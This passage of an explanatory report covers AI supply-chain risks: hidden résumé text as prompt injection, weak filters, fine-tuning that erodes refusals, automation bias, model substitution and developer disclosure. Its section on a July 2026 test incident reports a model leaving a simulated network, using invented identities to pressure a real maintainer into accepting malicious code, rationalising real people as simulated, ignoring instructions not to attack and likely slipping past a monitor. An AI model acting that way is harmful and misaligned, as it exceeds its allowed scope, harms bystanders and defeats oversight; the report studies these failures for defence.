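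The attack works because the model receives the software firm's instructions and the applicant's résumé as one stretch of text. It predicts what should come next from all of it, with no firm boundary between instructions and material to assess. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, but programmers can now send commands and data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. Developers can train a model to prioritize some instructions, and builders can mark outside content as data, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed.

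David C therefore recommends designing the product on the assumption that an attacker will sometimes mislead the model. At worst, a misled model can do roughly what the attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's content should have no more privileges than that person. A job applicant may not open other people's applications or send email from the employer's account, so the part of the product that reads résumés should not be able to either. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so it holds even when the model has been misled.

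Limits like these would not stop a hidden instruction from raising the applicant's own score, because the model is meant to produce a score. The product in the hiring example may make the trick harder to spot. It strips out the layout and keeps the text, so white letters on a white page reach the model as ordinary text. The firm could compare the extracted text with what a person would see on the page, and the employer could have a recruiter read the résumés that score highest. If the remaining risk is too great, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

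### Filters

An *input filter* checks text before it reaches the model, and an *output filter* checks the answer before anyone sees it. Filters can catch some dangerous requests that the model fails to refuse and some of its harmful answers. They can also block legitimate text, such as an applicant's request for disability adjustments, and lead the firm to trust them more than it should.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran 100 plainly harmful instructions through three moderation tools. OpenAI's flagged 17%, Detoxify 6% and Google's Perspective 4%. GPT-4, asked to judge the same examples against a written policy, flagged all of them. Filters may have improved in the three years since, but those that look for known phrases remain weak because an attacker can always reword an instruction.

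A filter may also work less well on text unlike its training examples. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, was less accurate on documents than on the model responses that made up most of its training data. They added a second model and counted a document as unsafe only if both models classified it as unsafe. A firm that buys a filter for chatbot conversations and uses it on résumés should expect a similar problem.

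### One leak and four failed controls

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* works through a case in which several of these parts fail together. A company runs a customer-service chatbot connected to a database. A prompt injection gets past the filters, and the chatbot reveals customers' personal data. CoSAI holds each of four parties to account for a different control:

- The model developer answers for how readily the model follows injected instructions, and for documenting the weaknesses it knows about.
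- The cloud host answers for keeping its customers' systems apart, so that an attack on one does not spread to others.
- The system builder answers for the filters, the checks on incoming text and the limits on what the chatbot can read.
- The deployer answers for classifying its data, deciding which data the chatbot may use and having a plan for incidents.

If responsibility is not divided among the parties, CoSAI expects the developer to blame the configuration, the host to blame its customer and the builder to blame the model's limitations, and all three could be partly right.

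Some of the four controls would have been more effective than others. A strict limit on database access would have prevented the leak however badly the model behaved. The host's separation would not have protected these customers, because the chatbot already had access to their records. The developer could only have made the attack less likely to work. The builder's limit on access depends on the deployer, because a builder may not know that a field is sensitive if nobody has classified it.

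CoSAI says each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own table of prompts departs from this principle. When a company buys finished software, the application developer is accountable for both the system prompt and the retrieved documents. When the company builds on a rented platform, it is accountable for the system prompt, but accountability for retrieved documents, where an attacker can hide instructions, is listed as "Shared".

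*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes a more general difficulty by comparing AI supply chains to a blended soup, whose ingredients are hard to separate. The chatbot leak is fairly easy to trace because access limits are a distinct piece of software. If the chatbot had instead been curt with certain customers, the cause might have been a combination of the model, two system prompts and a memory, with no failed control to find.

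### Further training

A software firm may also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples. Fine-tuning can teach the model a trade's vocabulary, the meaning of local qualifications or the format the product needs. If the examples are past hiring decisions, it can also teach the model the preferences of the people who made those decisions.

Fine-tuning a model may weaken its safeguards even when the training examples are harmless. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with Alpaca, a widely used collection of everyday instructions and answers. They tested models on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning them on one pass through the data, and counted the answers that GPT-4 gave the worst rating on a five-point scale. The share rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Adding several hundred examples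 of refusals to the training data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%.

Those models are now old, but later work has found the same problem in newer ones. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 saved versions of two small open models. Fine-tuning on two harmless datasets made the models substantially more likely to fulfil unsafe requests in every case. The size of the increase varied by chance. Two versions of a Llama model were trained for four passes through the same data, with the same settings except for the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. One fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests and the other 82%.

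The Llama model's safety fell much less when the researchers trained it on its own answers to the datasets' questions. This suggests that unfamiliar material reduces safety more than the training process itself does. That is a problem for customers, who usually fine-tune a model to teach it something unfamiliar.

The results for medical models from 2026 are more mixed. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test using Japanese conversations, gave Qwen3-8B a safety score of 5.60 and a medical version 4.50. The drop was larger for the 32-billion-parameter pair. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. The Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe model families became less safe, but UltraMedical consistently improved.

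UltraMedical did very badly on a different test in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). The UltraMedical version of Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 61.2% of high-risk medical questions, compared with 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B itself and 4.8% for another medical version of it. The two papers used different tasks and may have tested different UltraMedical models, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. They do show that a good result on one safety test is weak evidence of a good result on another.

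A loss of refusals differs from emergent misalignment, the broader change described earlier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures the two separately and compares each fine-tuned model with its original to avoid attributing existing faults to fine-tuning. A software firm could follow the same procedure, for example by checking whether the fine-tuned model in the hiring product still refuses when a recruiter asks for a list without anyone over 50.

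The firm that fine-tuned the model is best placed to measure and repair the damage, according to *SafeTune* (2026), which offers software for doing so. Fraser and colleagues think most well-meaning developers are probably unaware of the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend testing large models at several points during fine-tuning, not just at the end. Since chance makes such a difference, the firm should also test the exact version it intends to ship, and more than once.

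A firm can also have this problem even if it does no training itself. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations may take fine-tuned models from public collections without repeating the original safety training. The original developer's test results then apply to a different model from the one in the product.

### Services chosen while the system runs

The software firm can list the parts described so far before it sells the product, but with an agent it may know only which parts the agent could use. The recruitment agent from the first section might search the web for one applicant's former employer and not for another's, and a search result can influence its next step as much as an instruction can. Whoever writes the page it finds could attempt a prompt injection, even if no one at the software firm or the hiring employer has heard of the site.

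Many agents consist of several smaller ones. Schnurr describes an AI financial adviser made up of four agents, each with its own model, for data analysis, trading analysis, trade execution and risk assessment. Their interaction may produce behaviour that none of the models shows alone, so testing each one separately would not be enough.

Agents also make it harder to reconstruct what happened. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) examines this problem for agents that write software. Companies already keep lists of the components in their software, which they can use to find every product that contains a faulty component. These lists do not record which model and tools an agent used to make a particular change, or whether a person reviewed it. An injected instruction or an unapproved model could alter the result without leaving a trace in the code. The paper proposes recording this information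 while the agent works and refusing to release any change whose record is missing or cannot be verified.

A hiring product could do something similar by storing the model version, the searches, the pages read and the recruiter's review with each shortlist. The builder can also restrict the agent to approved services and block its access to applicants' files while it reads the open web. An approved search engine can still return a page with false information about a former employer. The stored record would help the employer discover the mistake later, but only if someone had a reason to check it.

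## Risks that arise in use, and how failures at the three levels combine

An unchanged system can become more dangerous when a new customer uses it on different people or for a more serious decision. Tan and colleagues give the example of software that scores essays slightly inaccurately. The errors matter little when students use the scores as feedback on ungraded homework. They matter more when a school uses the scores as marks, and more still when an exam board uses the scores in a national examination that decides who can go to university.

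How much the warehouse supervisor's score of 61 matters also depends on how the employer uses it. If the employer had used the scores only to decide which résumés to read first, and had eventually read all 300, a poor score would have delayed her application by a few days. This employer stopped after 40, so the score determined the outcome of her application.

### People, scale and choice

Errors harm some groups more than others, and Tan and colleagues suggest that a system used on vulnerable people may need a lower threshold for what counts as harm. They also consider whether people can avoid the system. A customer who can ask for a human agent does not have to use a chatbot that misunderstands her dialect. If a welfare office replaces its staff with that chatbot, the people who most need the office's services may be unable to get them. Job applicants can usually avoid a system only by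 not applying.

The number of people affected and the number of employers using the same product also matter. If one warehouse marks the supervisor down for her two years away from work, she can apply to another, but if most warehouses in her region use the product, she may get a low score from all of them. Each employer would see one rejected applicant and have no reason to suspect a pattern.

Test results often give little warning of such problems. Developers usually measure accuracy on examples set aside from the collection they used for training. This works if the people the system deals with later resemble the people in the collection, but Tan and colleagues say they often don't. Even a good measurement of accuracy doesn't show a customer how much damage each error will do. An error rate for face recognition, for instance, doesn't measure the harm to an innocent person whom the police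 arrest because of a false match.

### How common the condition is

A hospital alert might catch 90% of the patients who have a certain condition (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clear 95% of those who don't (its *specificity*). A nurse who receives an alert wants to know how likely it is that this patient has the condition, which also depends on how common the condition is.

The hospital first uses the alert in a specialist unit where 20% of patients have the condition. Out of 10,000 patients, 2,000 have it, and the alert catches 1,800 of them. It also goes off for 5% of the other 8,000, which makes 400 false alarms. Of the 2,200 alerts, 1,800 (about 82%) are correct.

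The hospital then extends the alert to its general wards, where only 1% of patients have the condition. Out of 10,000 patients there, the alert catches 90 of the 100 who have it and goes off for 495 of the 9,900 who don't. Only 90 of the 585 alerts are right, or about 15%. If *p* is the share of patients with the condition, the general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

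The vendor could truthfully quote the same 90% and 95% for both places. But nurses on the general wards would have to check six or seven patients for every real case, and they might reasonably start to ignore the alert. The hospital could have predicted this before extending the alert, since the calculation needs only the vendor's two percentages and a rough estimate of how common the condition is.

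The example favors the vendor because it assumes that the 90% and 95% figures also hold on the general wards. Patients there may have milder or earlier cases, which are harder to detect, or other illnesses that look similar.

### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case from American hospitals involved a change of this kind. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors want to treat it early. Epic, which sells medical-records software, developed a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from hospital records. It built the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

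*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The researchers measured accuracy by the *area under the curve*, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's own documents reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

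At the threshold the researchers used, Epic's model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 67%. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. This was partly because sepsis is rare, but also because the model had a sensitivity of only 33% and a specificity of 83%. On the same patients, about 56% of the stays flagged by the alert in the previous example, with its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would have involved sepsis.

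Correct alerts were often of little use because doctors had already recognised the illness. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to teams that want to check many patients. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more patients with sepsis. The choice of threshold cannot explain the gap in area under the curve between 0.63 and 0.76, because that measure takes every threshold into account. Differences in the patients and in the definition of sepsis are more likely explanations.

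Epic later changed the product. The health news site STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* (2022) that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on orders for antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert that relies on the order may come too late to help. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe the accuracy of the original version, not the current one. A hospital that follows Epic's recommendation takes on some of the work of a model developer and needs people who can do it.

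### When a person checks the result

Employers and hospitals often have a person check an unreliable score. How well that works depends partly on what the product lets the person see and do. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* examined a recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to introduce. The researchers interviewed the vendor's staff, recruiters, managers and two people who had used the tool as job candidates elsewhere. They then drew the recruitment process as a network showing what information goes into each decision and what comes out.

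In this tool, a chatbot asks each candidate a series of questions and records the answers. A separate part of the system translates the answers, scores each one on its own, and combines the scores into a ranked list. Scoring one answer at a time gives a model little information from which to infer a candidate's background. The vendor also tested the scoring models it used most and detected no gender or ethnic bias. However, outsourced human assessors sometimes do the scoring, and because they see the whole interview, prejudice has more opportunity to influence the result.

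A recruiter can open any answer and see its score, but the screen does not show whether a model or a person gave it. The recruiter can't change a score, so anyone who disagrees with the ranking has to work around it, while accepting it takes no effort. In a large recruitment round, recruiters may not have time to read all the answers. The researchers concluded that this design encourages *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. They inferred the risk from the design and did not measure how often recruiters accepted bad scores, since the municipality had not yet introduced the tool.

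The vendor had said that its tool only supports recruiters, who make the decisions themselves. Its risk assessment focused on the accuracy and fairness of the models, and did not fully address automation bias or the human assessors. The municipality could therefore end up responsible for reviewing scores with a tool that makes those scores hard to challenge.

Candidates lacked information too. The vendor told them that AI would interview and evaluate them, without mentioning that a person might do the scoring. The candidates interviewed also did not realise that the friendly chatbot played no part in the evaluation, so they may have adapted their answers to the wrong evaluator.

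*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how far people follow wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists classified breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, this fell to about 20% for the least experienced and about 45% for the most experienced.

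Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose between job applicants of different races, some with recommendations from a simulated AI. People who had no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor. The study was online and participants were not hiring anyone, so professional recruiters might be more careful, though they might also have less time.

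How much time they have depends on their employer. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, argues that regulation concentrates on whether the technology is sound and pays too little attention to the organisation using it. A multinational with its own lawyers and audit procedures differs greatly from a small recruitment company using a tool it bought, yet EU law puts both uses in the same risk category. Terren's point about organisations is persuasive, but one of the examples fits it poorly. A hiring system ranked graduates of women's colleges lower, which Terren attributes to past hiring decisions and weak oversight rather than to a technical failure. But a model that has learned a bias from past decisions is faulty, so both the model and the organisation failed in that case.

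### Multiplying failures along the chain

A simple formula can estimate how often such combined failures will cause harm:

expected harms = uses × share that are hazardous × model failure rate × share missed by filters × share missed by reviewers

A use is *hazardous* if a bad answer could do real damage. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows how many cases remain after each step.

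| Factor | Where it arises | Value | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses in a year | Use | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that are hazardous | Use | 1% | 10,000 |
| Model failure rate in those uses | Model | 5% | 500 |
| Share of failures that filters miss | System | 20% | 100 |
| Share of the rest that reviewers miss | Use | 50% | 50 |

The model fails 500 times a year. The filters catch 400 of those failures and the reviewers catch 50 more, which leaves 50 expected harms. If the number of uses doubles while the model's failure rate and the safeguards' catch rates stay the same, expected harms double too.

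The formula is also useful when someone doesn't know one of the numbers. If the model's failure rate could be anywhere between 1% and 10%, expected harms lie between 10 and 100. Suppose the employer gives its reviewers more time, and they now miss 25% of the failures they review instead of 50%. The range falls to between 5 and 50. So the employer can tell that better review will halve the expected harm, even if it doesn't know how often the model fails. But it can't tell whether the remaining harm is acceptable, because 5 harms and 50 harms might call for different decisions.

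The formula counts every harm equally, so an organisation would need separate estimates for a delayed application and a missed case of sepsis. It also gives only an average. An average of 50 harms a year could mean about one a week, or several years with few harms followed by hundreds after a faulty model update.

### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Each rate in the formula must describe the cases that reach that step. The reviewers' 50%, for example, must be the share they miss of the failures that got past the filters. An organisation that tests its filters and its reviewers separately and multiplies the results assumes that the two fail independently. That assumption can be badly wrong when the same cause makes both fail.

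In a hypothetical case, 400 of the 500 failures in the table are obvious and 100 are subtle. The filters catch all the obvious ones and none of the subtle ones, so they miss 20%. Reviewers, tested separately on all 500, miss 250, or 50%. The number of harms depends on which 250 the reviewers miss, and the separate tests don't show this. If the 250 include all the subtle failures, the reviewers will catch nothing that gets past the filters, and there will be 100 harms, twice the estimate. If the reviewers catch every subtle failure, there will be no harms.

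In the hiring example, missing knowledge might be a shared cause of failure. A model that misjudges a Polish apprenticeship certificate may write a plausible justification for its judgment. A filter for offensive or illegal text wouldn't be designed to block it, and a recruiter who has never seen such a certificate may believe it. A second model that checks the first may make the same mistake if it was trained on similar data. Attackers look for shared weaknesses. Someone who finds hidden text that gets past every safeguard can put it in hundreds of résumés, so failure rates for ordinary résumés are of little use in estimating that risk.

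Over-reliance is a shared cause as well, because the model's mistake leads to the reviewer's. In the mammography experiment, the least experienced radiologists were wrong about 80% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a system whose suggestions were wrong only 5% of the time, they would misjudge about 23% of all the X-rays, most of them despite a correct suggestion. A hospital that measured only this overall rate might put 23% into the formula, when the correct figure is 80%, the share of the system's errors that its reviewers miss.

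### The July 2026 test incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents can attack computer networks. Each agent had to obtain a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents went outside the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

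Anthropic was the model developer. The institute was both system builder and deployer, because it connected the model to its tools, wrote the instructions and ran the test. The maintainer was an affected person with no connection to the test.

The choice of model clearly mattered. The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions in ten runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those were among the 43 runs of Mythos 5. The tenth was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs of the other five models. The comparison is imperfect because some runs had faulty instructions that ruled out the part of the network needed for the intended solution. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos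 5 tried the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it had such instructions. But UK AISI also found unauthorised actions in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions cannot explain all of them.

The test's settings let the model's conduct reach real people. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with these settings attacked real targets. The settings explain how an attack could leave the simulation, but most runs had the same internet access and stayed within bounds.

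The institute chose such settings because it wanted to know the most a capable attacker could do with these models, and active filters would have hidden some of that. This aim also made every run hazardous, because each agent had orders to attack something. Since the network was a simulation, a model might have had some reason to think that the people it found online were part of the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that last explanation for the institute. In long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack every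 time, though when asked separately it usually answered that continuing would harm a real person. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model favoured whatever conclusion allowed it to continue with the task. For example, when it found instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, it concluded that the maintainer was an artificial character. Many real programmers use such assistants, so the instructions did not show this. The researchers rely heavily on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reach their decisions. But the finding that Mythos 5 continued despite the added evidence does not depend on that reasoning.

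The team also ran eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to measure how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four, including Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 1% or less. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated.

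According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have helped the newer Claude models do better, while the institute cannot rule out that they simply recognised a safety test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary products. But if the newer models did better because they recognised the test, a company that relied on the low rates could be using a model that is no safer than the old one.

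A model's failure rate may also not be fixed. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, the main reason in its written reasoning was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account. For Opus 5 and several other models, it was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that models stopped by obstacles may attack more often when they face fewer. A system builder who gives such a model wider access could therefore raise its failure rate as well as the damage each failure can do.

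Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests. It told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected. The other organisation had connected the model on purpose, but in both cases Mythos 5 acted against real targets. Järviniemi and colleagues write that Anthropic also found the model's reasoning biased towards treating these targets as simulated.

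That bias could also defeat a safeguard. Anthropic's monitoring system, which checks a model's activity afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in Anthropic's own incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's usual miss rate would therefore underestimate the risk, because the monitor is most likely to miss the cases in which the model has convincingly justified an attack.

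In UK AISI's test, the developers' filters were turned off, so the only remaining check was review by people outside the institute. One maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public became suspicious of it and opened it in an isolated environment where it could do no damage. UK AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It has since decided to require a specific justification for internet access and to monitor tests as they run. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

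## Why deployers and users cannot see design decisions

The employer in the hiring example can see that the warehouse supervisor scored 61, but not the instructions, model version or training choices that produced the number. An organisation's *visibility gap* is the difference between what it must know to manage a risk and what it can find out. The gap has several causes, and a remedy for one may not fix another. For example, a law can force a supplier to reveal a secret, but not a fault that the supplier has never noticed.

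Reed and colleagues give three reasons why organisations that use AI may be unaware of risks they are supposed to manage. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. They may also not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, so they appear only when someone uses the finished system. Risks are also harder to see because many customers can reach a model only through an interface, their contracts cover only their direct supplier, and the model may change without notice.

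### Secrets, unknown faults and combinations

The software firm knows whether its product sends employment dates to the model, and could tell the employer in a single email. If the firm refuses, the employer can decline to buy the product until it answers, or legislators can require the firm to answer.

Developers cannot disclose what they do not know, even when customers demand it. If a model contains a well-hidden backdoor that its developer has not found, the developer could publish everything it knows about the model and customers would still not learn of the backdoor. Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Finding such errors requires more testing, as well as customers who report odd results to the developer.

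A risk that arises from combining parts can escape notice even when every company has tested its own part. In the document-search experiments described earlier, one model became the least safe of the group only when it received relevant documents. Its developer could have published accurate safety results, and a builder could have checked every document, without either discovering the problem. Someone has to test the assembled product, and the system builder is usually the first company able to do so.

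### What an interface hides

A firm that downloads an open model can check what it is running, but a firm that uses a model through an interface has to trust the provider about which model wrote each answer. According to *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), customers typically receive only limited technical data, such as the probabilities of the five most likely next pieces of text. The paper adds that providers may be tempted to secretly substitute a smaller model, or a *quantized* one, which stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, because large models are expensive to run and customers want quick answers.

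Honest providers also differ. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists settings that providers choose without documenting, including the randomness of word choice, penalties for repetition and default system prompts. Two cloud hosts could therefore both run the model they advertise and still give the supervisor different scores.

Customers' own records are also often incomplete. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) notes that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped a particular result. This part of the problem should be fairly easy to fix. The provider could return the version and settings with every answer, and the software firm could store them with the score.

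### The accountability horizon

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. The employer has a contract with the software firm, the software firm has one with the cloud host, and the cloud host has one with the model developer. The employer can ask the software firm which model it uses, but usually has no right to ask the developer how it tested that model. This is one reason a company can see only so far along the chain, a limit that Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the accountability horizon.

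Each company can see only part of the supply chain, and the limit of what it can see is its horizon. If the software firm publishes a list of suppliers, the employer may be able to identify the cloud host, but not the people who judged the model's answers during training. The developer can identify those people but not the employer. Neumann and colleagues apply the idea to system prompts, since each organisation can see only the layer it wrote.

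The supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues is an attempt to trace, from outside, relationships beyond what each company can see. It can connect companies that have no contract with each other. One entry links OpenAI to ByteDance, which used OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's cloud service. A language model extracted the relationships from public documents, and the researchers checked 50 by hand. They confirmed 45 in every detail, found one mistake, and could not check the other four because the sources were unavailable.

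The map's omissions are a bigger problem than its errors. After the researchers merged repeated reports from the same month, about 80% of the relationships appeared in only one document. Any one of these would probably be missing if a company had decided against a press release. The searches were in English and started from large model companies, so the map covers small software firms less well. It also connects organisations rather than products, so an employer might learn that its software firm buys from OpenAI, but not which model scores résumés.

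Contracts can give deployers and users information about design decisions made further up the supply chain if each supplier promises to pass on what it receives from the one before. This works only as far as every company in between agrees, and a small software firm has little power to make a large model developer agree.

### Models that change without notice

A customer who finds out which model a product uses may soon be wrong, because the model can change. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that all 13 developers they examined published a change log, but six disclosed no procedure for numbering and retiring versions. Without such a procedure, a software firm may struggle to tell what has changed or make sure it is using the right version.

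Amazon's answers to the index became less informative between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it promised to notify customers when it released a new version of its Titan text models and to give them time to switch. In 2025 it said it does not publicly disclose versioning procedures for its newer Nova models, though its Bedrock service labels each model with its life-cycle stage. Customers can use these labels for planning, but can't learn from them how the next version will treat a career gap.

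A provider may also serve a different model from the one it sells. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a test for this, notes that the price gap between leading and budget models gives resellers a reason to serve the budget model instead. The best evidence that this happens concerns *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developer does not offer it.

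*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such services, which had supplied models for 187 research papers. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the most popular services, using a *fingerprint*, a set of questions whose answers help to tell one model from another. Eleven (46%) failed the check, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through Google's own interface, while the models that the three services sold under that name answered about 37% correctly.

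Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint matching a different model suggests substitution but does not prove it, and that a poor test score alone could have other causes. They also excluded official interfaces, documented cloud channels such as Microsoft's and resellers that disclose their routes, so the 46% does not measure how often those substitute models. The finding matters to an employer mainly because the employer cannot see which route its software firm has chosen. Researchers had more reason than most to check, yet of 92 projects from two 2024 conferences that used language models through an interface, 21 relied on at least one shadow service.

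Catching a dishonest provider without accusing honest ones is hard. *AgentProv* (2026) found that tests based on a model's wording can wrongly flag a provider that has only added its own system prompt. *API-TAIL* reports that substituting a cheaper model for only some requests is also difficult to detect, because honest providers' undocumented settings change the answers too. It is simpler for a software firm to buy through a documented channel and insist on a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement.

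### What model developers disclose

The index by Wan and colleagues is the most systematic measure of what developers tell the public. It consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company built its flagship model, what the model is like and how people use it. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two people separately scored every answer and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then object or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

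The companies scored an average of 40.7 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The table shows the average share of points that companies earned on selected subjects.

| Subject | Examples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | Size, languages, subject areas | 15% |
| Usage data | Amount and type of use, countries | 25% |
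| Computing power for training | Hardware, energy, emissions | 26% |
| Impact | Products and large customers that use the model | 29% |
| Risks | Results of risk tests, names of outside testers | 32% |
| Release | Change log, versions, terms of use | 69% |
| Acceptable use | Permitted and prohibited uses, enforcement | 69% |
| Protections for products | Recommended safeguards, guidance for builders | 75% |

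A software firm can therefore usually find out what it may not do with a model and how the developer advises it to protect its product. It is much less likely to find out which languages were in the training data, information that might have warned it about Polish certificates. Eight of the 13 companies earned no points for the properties of their data.

Developers also publish more about what their models can do than about what can go wrong. Twelve of the 13 published results of capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. A customer comparing two models by their published scores can't tell whether the higher-scoring one is more capable or had more of the test questions in its training data.

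The index measures disclosure, not safety, so a company can earn a point by publishing an unflattering fact. It counts only public information. A large customer may learn more in confidence, but a small software firm probably won't.

### How much of the fall is real

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two averages cover different companies. Stanford CRFM's summary page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists four newcomers: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall. The nine companies in both years' indexes lost only five or six points on average. The remaining three points or so of the fall occurred because the companies that left the index had scored better than those that stayed.

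Changes in the questions may also explain part of the loss among the nine companies. Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 were new and nine were unchanged. Some of the revised questions became stricter. In 2024, for example, a company earned a point for almost any clear description of what its model could do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. The researchers had to write the initial reports for Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own in 2024. Reports that the researchers wrote scored about half as high as those the companies wrote. Outsiders cannot find unpublished facts, but companies that decline to report may also be more secretive in general.

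Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously given. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but did not answer the same question in 2025. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed the size of its training data. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Over the same period, IBM's score rose from 64 to 95 and Writer's from 56 to 72. Several large developers became more secretive, but the general trend was much weaker than the 17-point fall suggests.

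The latest edition, from December 2025, covers models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have replaced. Wan and colleagues expected scores for training data to rise in 2026, because EU law requires developers to publish a summary of that data.

### What agent builders disclose

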